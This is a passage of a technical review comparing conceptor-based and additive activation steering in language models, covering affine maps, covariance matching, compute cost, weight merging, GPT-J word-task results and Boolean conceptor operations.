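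So an uncentred conceptor fitted to one kind of example can work partly by adding a vector. In a real model, the effect depends on where the offset and the behaviour lie relative to each other in activation space. Nobody appears to have measured this for the published conceptors.

Centring on general text removes both the offset and this effect. After centring, the neutral activation has no mood to scale, so its mood stays at 1 for any gain. At β = 2 the cheerful activation becomes more cheerful and the gloomy one gloomier. Mean-centring improves an added vector by removing an irrelevant component, but here it also removes the only thing that pushed all three activations in the same direction. The centred form therefore seems best suited to behaviours that the prompt already weakly evokes.

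### Whether a conceptor can do everything addition can

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues make a strong claim for multiplication, that any effect of additive steering is also achievable by a conceptor. They base it on a measurement. They pool the activations of positive and negative sentences, take the ten largest directions, and compute how much of the difference-in-means vector Δ lies within them:

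capture = ‖VVᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where the columns of V are the ten directions. For sentiment on the Gemma models this is at least 95%, against about 10% when the activations come from one pole only. Capture was lower on Qwen and the gap was smaller for political leaning, but pooling gave the higher figure there too.

The measurement supports the claim that the pooled examples extend along Δ, but not the conclusion about steering, because a conceptor can contain a direction without moving activations along it. In the made-up case, pooling equal numbers of cheerful and gloomy examples without centring gives an almost diagonal matrix that keeps 94% of the mood entry. Its outputs at β = 1 are as follows.

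| | Gloomy (9, −1) | Neutral (9, 1) | Cheerful (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided conceptor | (8.9, −0.9) | (8.9, 1.0) | (8.9, 2.9) |

Almost nothing has changed, because the two poles nearly cancel the association between offset and mood that made the one-sided conceptor work. The remaining effect scales the mood each activation already has, without changing its sign. Addition instead increases every activation's mood by 4, including those that started at zero.

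No choice of gain β or aperture makes multiplying by a conceptor C equivalent to adding a nonzero vector v. Equivalence would require βCh = h + v for every activation h. At h = 0 the left side is zero and the right side is v, so v must be zero. The same argument applies to every linear map, including interpolation.

The paper's appendix tests this point on sentiment in the smaller Gemma model. It compares the two-sided conceptor with the standard difference-in-means vector, which points towards positive sentiment, and with the reverse of that vector. The score is the win ratio, the share of prompts on which steering moved the answer in the desired direction. That direction is more positive for positive prompts and evidently more negative for negative ones.

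| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Vector towards positive | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Vector towards negative | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Each vector steers toward one pole, positive or negative. Adding the negative vector makes answers to negative prompts more negative and works against the tone of positive prompts. The conceptor has no setting for selecting a pole. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues read its scores as evidence that it amplifies both poles, but on negative prompts it succeeded slightly less than half the time.

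The aim was to strengthen whichever sentiment is present, and a fixed vector is poorly suited to that. An engineer who wants a model to be cheerful regardless of the prompt needs to shift its activations, as adding a vector does.

### Affine maps

Multiplying out the centred form shows that it does contain a shift:

h' = βCh + (I − βC)μ

The second term is the same for every activation, so the map is affine, meaning it multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Steering by addition is the affine map with matrix I and constant βv.

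Whether the constant helps depends on μ. The centred form leaves μ unchanged and moves other activations towards it in directions where βc_j is below 1, or away from it where βc_j is above 1. If μ is the mean of general text, the shift is back towards general text. If μ is the mean of the cheerful examples and the conceptor is fitted after subtracting that mean, both factors are 0.5 and the three activations become (9.5, 2), (9.5, 3) and (9.5, 4) at β = 1. The gloomy one gains 3 in mood, the neutral one 2, and the cheerful one 1. This avoids one weakness of addition, which moves an activation just as far when it already shows the behaviour.

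*From Steering Vectors to Conceptors*, a manuscript by Abreu, Postmus and colleagues from 2025, discusses affine maps of this kind. According to *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, the 2025 manuscript's maps already include centring and the amplification of chosen directions.

Even an affine conceptor with one reference point cannot reproduce addition exactly, because it leaves μ unmoved and addition moves every point. Using two reference points removes the restriction:

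h' = W(h − μ_source) + μ_target

If W = I, this adds the difference-in-means vector. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the W that gives source activations, such as those of toxic text, the statistics of target activations while changing the source activations as little as possible.

If only the means have to match, the answer is W = I. The map changes each activation h by (W − I)h + b, where b is the constant, and the average change has to equal μ_target − μ_source. The average squared size of the change is the squared size of its average plus its variance. Since the average is fixed, this is smallest when the variance is zero, which means every activation changes by the same vector. Adding a vector is therefore the least disruptive way to move a mean, a justification the usual method had lacked.

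If the covariances have to match as well, a matrix becomes necessary:

W = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

where Σ_s and Σ_t are the covariance matrices of the source and the target. When the two share their eigenvectors, W scales each direction by the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Suppose the source has variance 1 in two directions and the target has 4 and 0.25. Then W doubles deviations in the first direction and halves them in the second, and the spread matches the target's. A conceptor centred on the target's mean, at α = 1 and β = 1, scales the same directions by 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves variances of 0.64 and 0.04. It uses only the target's spread and ignores the source's, so it does not generally turn one set of activations into something shaped like the other.

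W has a cost of its own, since the formula requires covariance matrices of full rank, which a hundred examples do not provide.

The standard approach to removing unwanted behaviour also belongs to this family. *MIDSTEER* proves that it is a special case of LEACE, an affine method that erases a concept so that no linear classifier can recover it.

Another affine map gives the conceptor a different job. *A conceptor by any other name*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes transplanting a concept from a donor activation:

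h' = (I − C)h + C h_donor

Here C determines which directions to overwrite, and the donor supplies the new values. The post's example is a model that should talk like a pirate but keep speaking Chinese when the prompt is in Chinese. In the made-up case, if we subtract the pooled mean from the two-sided examples and use the cheerful mean as the donor, the gloomy activation becomes (9.5, 4.7) and the cheerful one (9.5, 4.9). This makes a two-sided conceptor useful, because the donor sets the pole, which the matrix cannot do. The post includes no experiments, so how well this works in a language model is an open question.

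### The case for regions over points

In his bachelor's thesis, Postmus argues for conceptors because they represent the steering target with a set of activations rather than a single point. The argument for preferring the set has three premises.

1. An average discards the covariance of the examples.
2. The covariance carries information about the behaviour.
3. Multiplying by C uses that information to change the output.

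Averaging certainly loses the covariance, but this only matters if the spread has something to do with the behaviour.

Singh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that covariance helps. They compared matching only the means with matching both the means and the covariances. In one experiment, they moved representations of men's short biographies towards those of women's, trained a classifier to predict each person's profession, and measured the difference in how often it was right for men and for women. In another, they steered GPT-2 large away from toxic text by editing the final hidden state whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean.

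| Measure (lower is better) | Unsteered | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Probability of toxic output, GPT-2 large | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity of that output | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

In the gender test, covariance clearly carried information that the means missed, but using it lowered accuracy by one or two points. In the toxicity test, the gain came with less fluent text. The comparison used the translation vector at its natural length, so a longer vector might have reduced toxicity as much, with the same loss of fluency. Another test moved tweets in Standard American English towards African-American English before classifying their sentiment, and the two methods reduced bias about equally. Only the toxicity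 test involved generated text.

Research on steering with single vectors gives reason to doubt that most behaviours need more than one direction. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful single vector often exists and that the difficulty is in finding the right layer and strength for it. They studied 20 concepts, such as apathy and a tendency to explain everything in terms of cooking, on three models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. For each concept they computed 500 difference vectors, from five pairs of contrasting prompts applied to 100 questions, and then searched over layers and strengths for the best result. The best layer differed between concepts, so a study that uses one layer for all of them will record some failures that a better layer would have avoided. When the search was limited to the 15 layers where the difference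 vectors agreed most, it took an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to come within 5% of the best result, and the best result barely changed.

The same study also found a limit to steering with a single direction. For some concepts, the difference vectors within one question point in similar directions, but those directions change from question to question, so the average vector suits few inputs well. Robertson and colleagues measure this by dividing the average cosine similarity within questions by the average over all pairs. Higher ratios went with lower best steering scores (r = −0.46) and longer searches (r = 0.44). The first correlation explains about a fifth of the variation in the scores. The search covered only single vectors, so its results don't show how much a second direction would have added.

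Concepts with many possible values are the clearest candidates for being represented by a region. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* models such concepts as affine subspaces, which generalise a single direction to several and can include an offset. Sampling different points from the subspace steers the model towards different behaviours related to the concept. This method uses the region as a set of possible targets, whereas a conceptor uses it to filter activations. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that conceptors and added vectors performed about the same where one direction accounted for most of a concept's activations, which is consistent with both lines of work.

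So covariance does seem to matter for some behaviours, but it has to be the right covariance. The rotation that Robertson and colleagues measured is in the differences between examples with and without the behaviour, whereas a conceptor usually describes the spread of the examples themselves. If U and V are paired activations with and without a trait, then

Cov(U − V) = Cov(U) + Cov(V) − Cov(U, V) − Cov(V, U)

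and, as *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* points out, nobody can work out the left side from Cov(U) alone. In all 21 combinations of model and trait examined there, conceptors fitted to the paired differences spread over more directions than those fitted to the trait examples.

The premise about multiplication is the weakest of the three, though it has a plausible mechanism. To answer with a country's capital, a model's activations must encode which country the prompt names. Activations from the capitals task vary along the directions that distinguish countries, so a conceptor keeps those directions and removes much of what is irrelevant to the task. Adding a vector shifts the activations for every prompt by the same amount and removes nothing.

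But the matrix may also contribute very little. With a wide aperture, it hardly distinguishes large directions in the data from small ones. At α = 10, the factors of the sentiment conceptor for the smaller Gemma model sum to 196.4 out of a possible 200, on average across layers. The average factor is therefore 0.98, and the matrix is almost a hard projection onto the span of the sentences. With a narrow aperture, the complement I − C comes close to the identity, so it leaves activations almost unchanged. In one experiment, removing the matrix from such a map while keeping its centre and gain caused no consistent loss of effect on the trait.

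A conceptor also has many more entries to estimate than a steering vector. For GPT-J, it has nearly 17 million compared with the vector's 4,096, and both are estimated from the same 100 prompts. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a toy experiment by Krasheninnikov and Krueger in which steering functions with more parameters had higher maximum performance but needed more data.

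### What a conceptor costs

Postmus and Abreu note that the time to compute a conceptor grows with the cube of d, because the formula inverts a d × d matrix. They report that a conceptor at d = 4,096 takes 67 megabytes, which is 4,096² numbers of four bytes each. A steering vector at the same d takes 16 kilobytes. At d = 8,192, the conceptor takes four times the memory and about eight times as long to compute.

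The extra computation is manageable. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report about 30 seconds per concept on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma. During generation, multiplying by C at one layer of GPT-J adds about 17 million multiplications per token, or 0.3%, to the roughly six billion the whole model already requires.

The memory figure can also be reduced. A conceptor fitted to 100 prompts has at most 100 nonzero factors, so those factors and their eigenvectors describe it completely. They take up 1.6 megabytes, and multiplying by them takes about 0.8 million operations instead of 17 million. The saving disappears for a conceptor fitted to thousands of examples.

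Tuning probably takes more compute than any of this. Addition has one parameter per layer, β, and a conceptor also has the aperture, α. In their comparison across layers, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues allowed nine apertures and seven combinations of form and strength, or 63 settings per layer, against four for each additive method. Testing each setting requires generating and scoring a new batch of text, and a method with more settings is also more likely to get a high best score by luck.

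### Merging the matrix into the model's weights

Postmus and Abreu suggest that a deployed model could avoid the extra multiplication, because C can be merged into the query, key and value weights of the next attention layer. These are the three matrices with which attention reads its input. If attention applied the query matrix W_Q directly to the activation, the suggestion would be correct, since

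W_Q(Ch) = (W_Q C)h

and one could compute W_Q C once and store it in place of W_Q. In a transformer, however, layer normalisation comes first and divides the activation by its own size. Steering the residual stream gives attention Ch divided by the size of Ch. The merged weights give it Ch divided by the size of h. In the made-up example the size of Ch is 88% of the size of h for the gloomy activation, 95% for the neutral one and 98% for the cheerful one, so no constant correction fixes the error.

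Normalisation cancels the gain β when steering acts on the residual stream, but in merged weights β multiplies both queries and keys. Attention scores therefore rise by a factor of β², which is 4 at β = 2, and attention concentrates on fewer tokens.

The skip connection, which carries the residual stream past each layer, causes a larger discrepancy. An edit to the residual stream reaches every later layer, but merging C into one layer's attention weights changes only the input to that attention layer. The unedited h still passes to the feed-forward network and the later layers, whereas Postmus and Abreu edit h before both parts of the layer. Replacing h using a conceptor fitted to 100 prompts removes most directions from the residual stream, while merging the conceptor into the weights removes none.

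A conceptor C can be merged exactly into the model's weights if it acts on the output of attention before that output is added to the residual stream, which is one of the two placements that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested. Attention ends with a multiplication by an output matrix W_O, which can be replaced with CW_O. A steering vector is easier to merge. If the preceding layer's feed-forward network has an output bias, adding βv to that bias has exactly the same effect as adding βv to the residual stream at every token.

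## Word tasks: conceptors against steering vectors

The first test of conceptors for steering large language models used word tasks, in which the model reads a word and has to give, for example, its antonym or its French translation. Postmus ran this test on GPT-J for his bachelor's thesis. He and Abreu then extended it for a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, adding a new search for good settings and a second model, GPT-NeoX. On GPT-J, conceptors beat both kinds of added vector by margins too large to be noise. The reason is less clear. The shape of the conceptor may matter, or it may be enough that replacement removes most of the old activation, while addition leaves it in place.

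### Procedure

Postmus's thesis covers six word tasks: antonyms (good → bad), past tenses (go → went), plurals (mouse → mice), French translations (hello → bonjour), capital cities (Netherlands → Amsterdam) and capitalization (word → Word). The word pairs come from a collection published by Todd and colleagues.

1. Draw ten word pairs at random, write them as a list, and delete the last answer. A shorter list of this kind would be "old:young, awake:asleep, dark:". Make 100 such prompts.
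2. Run GPT-J on them and record the activation vector of the final colon at the start of a chosen layer. By then the model should have worked out from the examples what the task is.
3. From the 100 vectors, compute a plain mean, a mean-centred vector, a conceptor and a mean-centred conceptor.
4. Give the model a single new word and a colon, such as "simple:", steer the activation at that layer, and check whether the most probable next token is the first token of the right answer.

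He tested 1,000 words per task at each layer from 9 to 16 and repeated the experiment five times with new prompts and new test words, for a total of 960,000 steered runs. Unsteered accuracy was low on every task, as expected when the prompt does not indicate the task.

### Results on GPT-J

Postmus and Abreu's paper gives these accuracies for antonyms and capital cities, in percent.

| Task | Addition | Centred addition | Conceptor | Centred conceptor |
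|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.54 | 31.20 | 52.14 | 52.82 |
| Capital cities | 32.04 | 63.90 | 81.62 | 85.32 |

Even the plain conceptor beats centred addition by 21 points on antonyms and 18 on capital cities. The thesis compares the methods on all six tasks at layer 14, where average accuracy was highest. Each figure is an average over the five runs.

| Task | Centred addition | Centred conceptor | Difference |
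|---|---|---|---|
| French translations | 5.6 | 48.0 | 42.3 |
| Capital cities | 57.4 | 79.4 | 21.9 |
| Antonyms | 24.3 | 46.1 | 21.8 |
| Past tenses | 82.9 | 91.2 | 8.3 |
| Plurals | 87.1 | 95.1 | 8.1 |
| Capital letters | 94.6 | 95.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 58.7 | 75.9 | 17.2 |

Conceptors' advantage over addition depends heavily on the task. The French task accounts for about 40% of the total advantage, and without it the average difference is 12 points. On the three tasks that only change the form of the word, addition already works well, so there is little room for improvement.

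Results varied little between runs, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.4 points, so the difference on each task is statistically clear, though only barely for capital letters. But this is weak evidence about other tasks. For the average over all tasks, Postmus reports a t-value of 64, which must be a mistake, because the means and standard deviations printed beside it give about 2.1. His analysis of variance is a better guide because it treats the six tasks as the sample. In that analysis, centred conceptors have the advantage over all layers, at 68.3% against 52.4%, with p = 0.04. This is reasonable evidence for an advantage on tasks of this kind, but six tasks are a small sample.

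The advantage also depends on the layer. At the earliest layers Postmus tested, conceptors did slightly worse than addition on average, but they did better from layer 11 onwards. He takes this to mean that conceptors work best where the model encodes the task most strongly. His use of one aperture for all eight layers may also have contributed. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, because every layer adds to the running sum, and a fixed aperture suppresses small activations more than large ones. A conceptor at layer 9 may therefore have been much more restrictive than one at layer 14.

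### Settings

For the thesis, Postmus tuned the settings on antonyms alone and used them for every task. He chose an aperture of 0.0125 for the plain conceptor and 0.05 for the centred one, a gain of 3.9 for both, and a strength of 2.3 for both added vectors. Using the same strength for both vectors could disadvantage centred addition, because subtracting the offset makes the vector considerably shorter. The plain conceptor's aperture is the smallest value his finer search could resolve, so the best value may be somewhat lower.

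Postmus and Abreu avoid the first problem by tuning each method separately at each layer. They searched over eight strengths for addition, and over four apertures and six gains for conceptors.

| | Thesis, layer 14 | Paper, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, centred addition | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| Antonyms, centred conceptor | 46.1 | 52.8 |
| Capital cities, centred addition | 57.4 | 63.9 |
| Capital cities, centred conceptor | 79.4 | 85.3 |

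Both methods gained six to seven points, and the gap between them stayed at about 21 or 22 points. Poor tuning of the added vector therefore doesn't explain the conceptor's lead, at least on these two tasks.

The paper's appendix lists 0.05 as the best aperture in most cases, while its conclusion recommends 0.1 as a compromise across all experiments. The choice matters because a direction that keeps half its size at 0.05 keeps four fifths at 0.1. An aperture of 0.05 with a gain of 2 is a good starting point for repeating the GPT-J experiment.

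Conceptors also had more chances of a lucky score, because they had 24 settings per layer and steering vectors had 8. This matters if Postmus and Abreu chose the settings on the same words they report, and the thesis does not mention a separate set of words for tuning. But the effect is small. With 1,000 test words and an accuracy near 50%, the standard deviation of a score due to chance is about 1.6 points. If all settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 24 would score about 3 points too high and the best of 8 about 2 points too high. Conceptors would therefore gain about one point over steering vectors, and averaging over five runs reduces this further. The thesis results also suggest that the effect is small, since five of the six tasks were not used for tuning and conceptors won on all five.

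An overlap between fitting words and test words could matter more. The thesis describes drawing both at random from the same list, with repeats when the list has fewer than 1,000 pairs. A hundred random draws from about 200 countries include about 40% of them, so in roughly that share of test questions, the country would also have been the last word of a fitting prompt. The conceptor lets through whatever lies in the span of the recorded activations, including anything specific to those countries, whereas the averaging that produces the steering vector mostly cancels what is specific to each country. The overlap could therefore help the conceptor more than the vector. It cannot explain the conceptor's whole lead, because the lead was as large or larger for antonyms and French words, which are far more numerous than countries. Fitting on one half of the countries and testing on the other would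 show whether the overlap favors the conceptor.

### What mean-centring does for each method

Centring raised the accuracy of vector addition by 10.7 points on antonyms and 31.9 on capital cities. It raised the accuracy of conceptors by 0.7 and 3.7 points.

Vector addition has more to gain from centring because adding the plain mean increases the shared offset. A conceptor only passes on part of the offset already present, so centring has much less to correct.

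It is harder to see why the centred conceptor works at all. After centring, multiplication can only rescale and mix what remains of the activation, and the prompt "simple:" doesn't indicate that the task is antonyms. A likely explanation is that the prompt has the same format as the fitting examples. Both end with a word and a colon, unlike most general web text. In the fitting examples this format always occurs with the task, so the conceptor can encode the association and produce the task from the format, just as the uncentred conceptor in the earlier example produced a cheerful mood from the shared offset.

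A made-up example shows the size of the effect. After the general mean is subtracted, the first entry of each activation represents the format and the second represents the task. The fitting examples have mean (6, 4). Around that mean, each entry has variance 1 and the two entries are uncorrelated. The new prompt's activation is (6, 0), so it contains the format but not the task.

| Method | Result | Task ÷ format |
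|---|---|---|
| No steering | (6, 0) | 0 |
| Centred addition, β = 1 | (12, 4) | 0.33 |
| Centred addition, β = 2.3 | (19.8, 9.2) | 0.46 |
| Centred conceptor, α = 1 | (5.0, 1.3) | 0.27 |
| Centred conceptor, α = 0.2 | (2.9, 1.8) | 0.61 |
| Addition of (0, 4), β = 1 | (6, 4) | 0.67 |

The ratio is 0.67 in the fitting examples. Centred addition approaches this ratio slowly because the vector (6, 4) adds more format to a prompt that already has enough, while the conceptor adds none. The conceptor still does worse than addition at a wide aperture, but at a narrow one it keeps little besides the long axis, so the result points almost the same way as the examples. The result is also short, which a gain above 1 can correct. This would fit the small apertures and the gains of 2 to 3.9 that worked best on GPT-J. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though changing the colon in the test prompts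 to another mark would be an easy way to do so.

As the last row of the table shows, subtracting the average of prompts that have the format but not the task leaves only the task in the added vector, which then reaches the ratio of the examples at once. These prompts could be bare ones such as "simple:" or lists with shuffled answers. Postmus and Abreu subtracted the average of web texts, which removes the general offset but leaves the format in. Their comparison therefore lacks the difference-in-means vector that most work on steering now uses, and that vector might close much of the gap.

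### How the model still finds the input word

Replacement discards most of the activation it is applied to, but the model still has access to the word it is supposed to translate. In the prompt "simple:", the word and the colon are separate tokens, each with its own activation vector at every layer. Steering changes only the vector at the colon, so every later attention layer can still use the unchanged vectors for "simple".

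The colon's activation only has to supply the instruction. An attention head forms a query from the colon's activation, compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, and copies information from those that match. If the steered activation encodes something like "give the antonym of the word before the colon", the later layers can look up that word and work out the answer. Even at layer 16, the latest in the thesis, at least twelve layers remain for this.

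It follows that the colon's activation may not need to contain anything about the particular word. In that case one could simply overwrite it with the mean of the fitting examples:

h' = v

This control uses no matrix and differs from plain addition only in deleting h before adding the same vector. Neither the thesis nor the paper includes it, and it is the most important omission for explaining the results.

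There is reason to think it would do well, because the plain conceptor in the thesis may come close to it already. At an aperture of 0.0125, a direction keeps more than half its size only if the examples typically measure more than 80 along it. Suppose that only the direction of the examples' mean is that large, and that all the others are much smaller. If u is this direction and c its factor, then

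βCh ≈ βc (u · h) u

The result points along u regardless of the word in the prompt. Only its length depends on the prompt, and layer normalisation removes most of the effect of length. The conceptor would then be a complicated way to replace the old activation with the task mean. Whether this happened depends on the eigenvalues, which neither the thesis nor the paper reports.

If overwriting the activation with the mean matched the conceptor's accuracy, the advantage over addition would come from deleting the old activation, and the ellipsoid would contribute nothing. If overwriting were clearly less accurate, that would be good evidence that the spread of the examples carries useful information, as Postmus argues. On GPT-NeoX the best gain was 1, and at that gain a conceptor cannot enlarge the activation in any direction. This suggests that much of the conceptor's advantage there comes from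 removal, but the association between format and task could have the same effect.

### Comparison with function vectors

Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues build from selected attention heads, are stronger on these tasks than either of the added vectors, averaging 57.5% on GPT-J at layer 9. The researchers rank the heads using lists with shuffled answers. These lists have the same format as the real ones, so the ranking should favour heads that carry the task over heads that carry the format.

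The centred conceptor's average of 75.9% is not directly comparable with the function vector's 57.5%. Both were measured on GPT-J, on six tasks from the same collection, with prompts that contained no examples. But the conceptor's score comes from its best layer with a tuned gain, while the function vector's comes from one early layer, with no search over layers or strengths. At the early layers, conceptors did slightly worse than even ordinary addition. A fair test would search the same layers and strengths for function vectors.

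### Single tokens and longer text

All these scores count only the first token of the answer. This can overstate accuracy, because a long French word may span several tokens and the model gets full credit for the first. The scores can also understate accuracy, because a sensible antonym scores zero if it differs from the one in the data. Postmus found some odd pairs there, such as "healthy tooth" as the only accepted opposite of "cavity". Both problems affect conceptors and vectors alike, so they distort the absolute scores more than the comparison.

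Nobody measured side effects, which is the more serious gap for practical use. Deleting most of an activation could badly damage the text that follows, and a test that stops after one token cannot detect this. Postmus acknowledges that the effect on grammar and on the model's general abilities is unknown. As a first step, he built conceptors for love and weddings on GPT-2 XL and printed a few continuations, which stayed on topic and read as grammatical English. He did not score them or compare them with continuations produced by vector addition.

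Later evidence is much less encouraging. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* tests the plain form h' = βCh on open-ended answers from three newer models, with conceptors fitted to seven personality traits. An automatic grader gave the answers an average coherence of 0 out of 100 for every trait and model, at gains of 1 and 2. Steering changed the activations of all tokens in this test, not just the one at the colon as in the word tasks, so no intact copy of the question reached the later layers. Success on word tasks therefore doesn't indicate whether a conceptor can steer a whole paragraph.

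In their abstract for the NeurIPS workshop, Postmus and Abreu also claim that conceptors reduce toxicity, which would require longer text to test. The thesis contains no toxicity experiment, and they leave the claim out of the abstract on their project page. The contributions they list in the paper are limited to word tasks and logical combinations of conceptors. Because there is no experiment to examine, the claim is best disregarded.

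### A rerun on three newer models

An appendix of *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* repeats the six word tasks on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fitted an uncentred conceptor and a plain mean to 100 prompts per task, with three random seeds. The conceptor did as well as addition or better in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

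These results support conceptors less than they seem to, because the comparison favoured them. At each layer, the conceptor could use any of 24 combinations of aperture and gain, while addition used a single strength, 2.3, which Postmus had found best for antonyms on GPT-J. A different model may well need a different strength. The added vector was also uncentred, and on GPT-J the uncentred vector trailed the plain conceptor by 32 points on antonyms and 50 on capital cities. With such a weak baseline, the conceptor's wins are less surprising than its four losses in 18 comparisons.

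The small test set makes the unequal search a much bigger problem than it was on GPT-J. Each task had only 32 test prompts, so one word changes accuracy by about 3 points, and chance typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about 9 points. If the 24 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 17 points too high. The actual inflation is smaller because all settings are tested on the same prompts and tend to fail on the same words. Averaging over seeds does not remove it, because the researchers took the maximum for each seed before averaging. The researchers themselves describe the results as a record of an earlier procedure with unequal searches, not as a fair benchmark.

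The scoring rule is also a problem because it counts a prediction as correct if it begins with the first three letters of the expected answer, ignoring case. A model that repeats the input therefore gets full marks on the capital-letters task. Repeating "walk" also counts when the answer is "walked", as does "cat" for "cats". So on three of the six tasks, a high score may only mean that the model copied the word. The tasks on antonyms, capital cities and French translations are less affected.

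The appendix also reports how accuracy correlates with tr(C²)/tr(C), an average of the fitted conceptor's factors that gives more weight to larger ones. Higher values went with lower accuracy under both the conceptor (ρ = −0.46) and addition (ρ = −0.45), so the ratio is little help in predicting when a conceptor is the better choice. The correlation may partly reflect differences between the models, since the average ratio was 0.08 for Llama and 0.51 and 0.62 for the two Qwen models.

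## Combining conceptors with AND, OR and NOT

An engineer may want two behaviours at once, or one behaviour without another that tends to come with it, but collecting new examples for every combination is slow. Jaeger defined versions of AND, OR and NOT that make a new conceptor from existing ones without the original activations. Postmus and Abreu tested AND on pairs of word tasks, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND and NOT on pairs of concepts such as political leaning and sentiment. OR and NOT work with any number of examples, but AND has problems when there are far fewer examples than dimensions, as is normal in a language model.

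### Deriving the three operations

Suppose conceptor A comes from a set of activations with second-moment matrix R_A, and conceptor B from another set with R_B, both at aperture α.

OR pools the two sets. If they are equally large, the pooled second-moment matrix is (R_A + R_B)/2. Jaeger drops the division by 2 and defines

A OR B = (R_A + R_B)(R_A + R_B + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Dropping the division has the same effect as multiplying the aperture by √2. Apart from that factor, a two-sided conceptor is the OR of the conceptors for its two poles.

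NOT is the complement:

NOT A = I − A

NOT turns a factor of 0.8 into 0.2. At aperture 1, the resulting conceptor is also that of a hypothetical data set with the same axes but eigenvalues 1/λ in place of λ.

AND follows from the other two through De Morgan's law, which equates "a and b" with "not (not a or not b)". Working this out gives

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

AND, OR and NOT are easier to understand using the ratio c/(1 − c), where c is the factor by which a conceptor scales a given direction. By the conceptor formula, this ratio equals α²λ. If A and B have the same eigenvectors, OR adds their ratios, NOT inverts a ratio, and AND inverts both ratios, adds them, and inverts the sum. OR therefore gives a direction a large factor if either A or B does, and AND does so only if both do.

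As a two-dimensional example, suppose R_A has eigenvalue 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, R_B has eigenvalue 4 in both, and α = 1. Activations in both sets are large in the first direction, but only B's are large in the second.

| Conceptor | Factor, first direction | Factor, second direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| NOT A | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A OR B | 0.89 | 0.81 |
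| A AND B | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| B AND NOT A | 0.19 | 0.67 |

AND mostly keeps the direction that A and B share, and B AND NOT A mostly keeps what is peculiar to B.

Postmus and Abreu give NOT in two forms, as I − C and as an expression in R⁻¹, and present them as equal. They agree only at α = 1. As Jaeger proves, NOT inverts the aperture, so the correct expression is

NOT C = R⁻¹(R⁻¹ + α²I)⁻¹

with α² where the ordinary conceptor formula has α⁻². This matters a lot at the apertures that work on GPT-J. At α = 0.05, a direction with λ = 400 has a factor of 0.5 under both C and NOT C. With α⁻² in the expression, NOT C would give 0.000006, and with Jaeger's version for aperture 1 it would give 0.0025. Postmus and Abreu also misprint De Morgan's law, whose correct form for OR is

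A OR B = NOT(NOT A AND NOT B)

Neither slip affects their experiment, which uses only AND. Anyone implementing NOT should use I − C, which is right at every aperture.

### How far this resembles logic

Many laws of ordinary logic hold for conceptors. Jaeger proves that De Morgan's laws hold, that the order and grouping of terms do not matter within a chain of ANDs or of ORs, and that two NOTs cancel. Distributivity fails, so A AND (B OR C) generally differs from (A AND B) OR (A AND C). The absorption rule also fails, so A AND (A OR B) need not equal A.

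Combining a conceptor with itself also changes it, whereas in logic "a or a" means the same as "a". A OR A raises a factor of 0.8 to 0.89, and A AND A lowers it to 0.67. Jaeger shows that this OR multiplies the aperture by √2 and this AND divides it by √2. Combining many similar conceptors with AND therefore shrinks even the directions they all share. For ten identical conceptors, a factor of 0.8 falls to 0.29.

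A AND NOT A can be nonzero, whereas in logic a contradiction is always false. If A scales a direction by 0.5, A AND NOT A scales it by 0.33. The result is zero only in directions where A's factor is exactly 0 or 1. When every factor is 0 or 1, the operations become ordinary set operations on subspaces. Otherwise they are closer to adding up evidence.

Adding up evidence is what Jaeger used them for in a test of speaker recognition. Nine men each recorded the Japanese vowel pair /ae/ 30 times for training. He fitted a conceptor C_j to the network states that each speaker's recordings produced, and combined the other eight into

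N_j = NOT(C_1 OR … OR C_9, leaving out C_j)

For a new recording with network response x, xᵀC_j x measures how well it fits speaker j, and xᵀN_j x measures how badly it fits all the other speakers. Out of 370 test recordings, the average number of errors was 8.4 with the first measure alone, 5.9 with the second alone, and 3.4 with their sum. Other methods of the time made between 4 and 10 errors. This suggests that OR and NOT can add useful information, but the experiment tested classification rather than steering, and N_j does not use AND.

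### "Both" in a sentence and "both" in a matrix

Combining two conceptors with AND keeps the directions in which both sets of examples have large activations. Suppose one conceptor is for French and the other is for plurals. If one direction encodes "answer in French" and another encodes "give the plural", activations along each direction are large in only one of the two sets, so AND weakens both directions. OR keeps both, so it seems to be the better match for a request for French plurals, although the name AND suggests otherwise.

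In practice the difference can be smaller, because the examples for both tasks have much in common. The made-up example for the word tasks had one entry for the prompt's format and one for the task. A second task adds a third entry. Suppose examples of the first task average (6, 4, 0) and examples of the second average (6, 0, 4), each with variance 1 in every direction, and examples of the two tasks combined would average (6, 4, 4). The new prompt, with the format but neither task, is (6, 0, 0).

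| Method | Result | Each task ÷ format |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two vectors, β = 2.3 | (19.8, 4.6, 4.6) | 0.23 |
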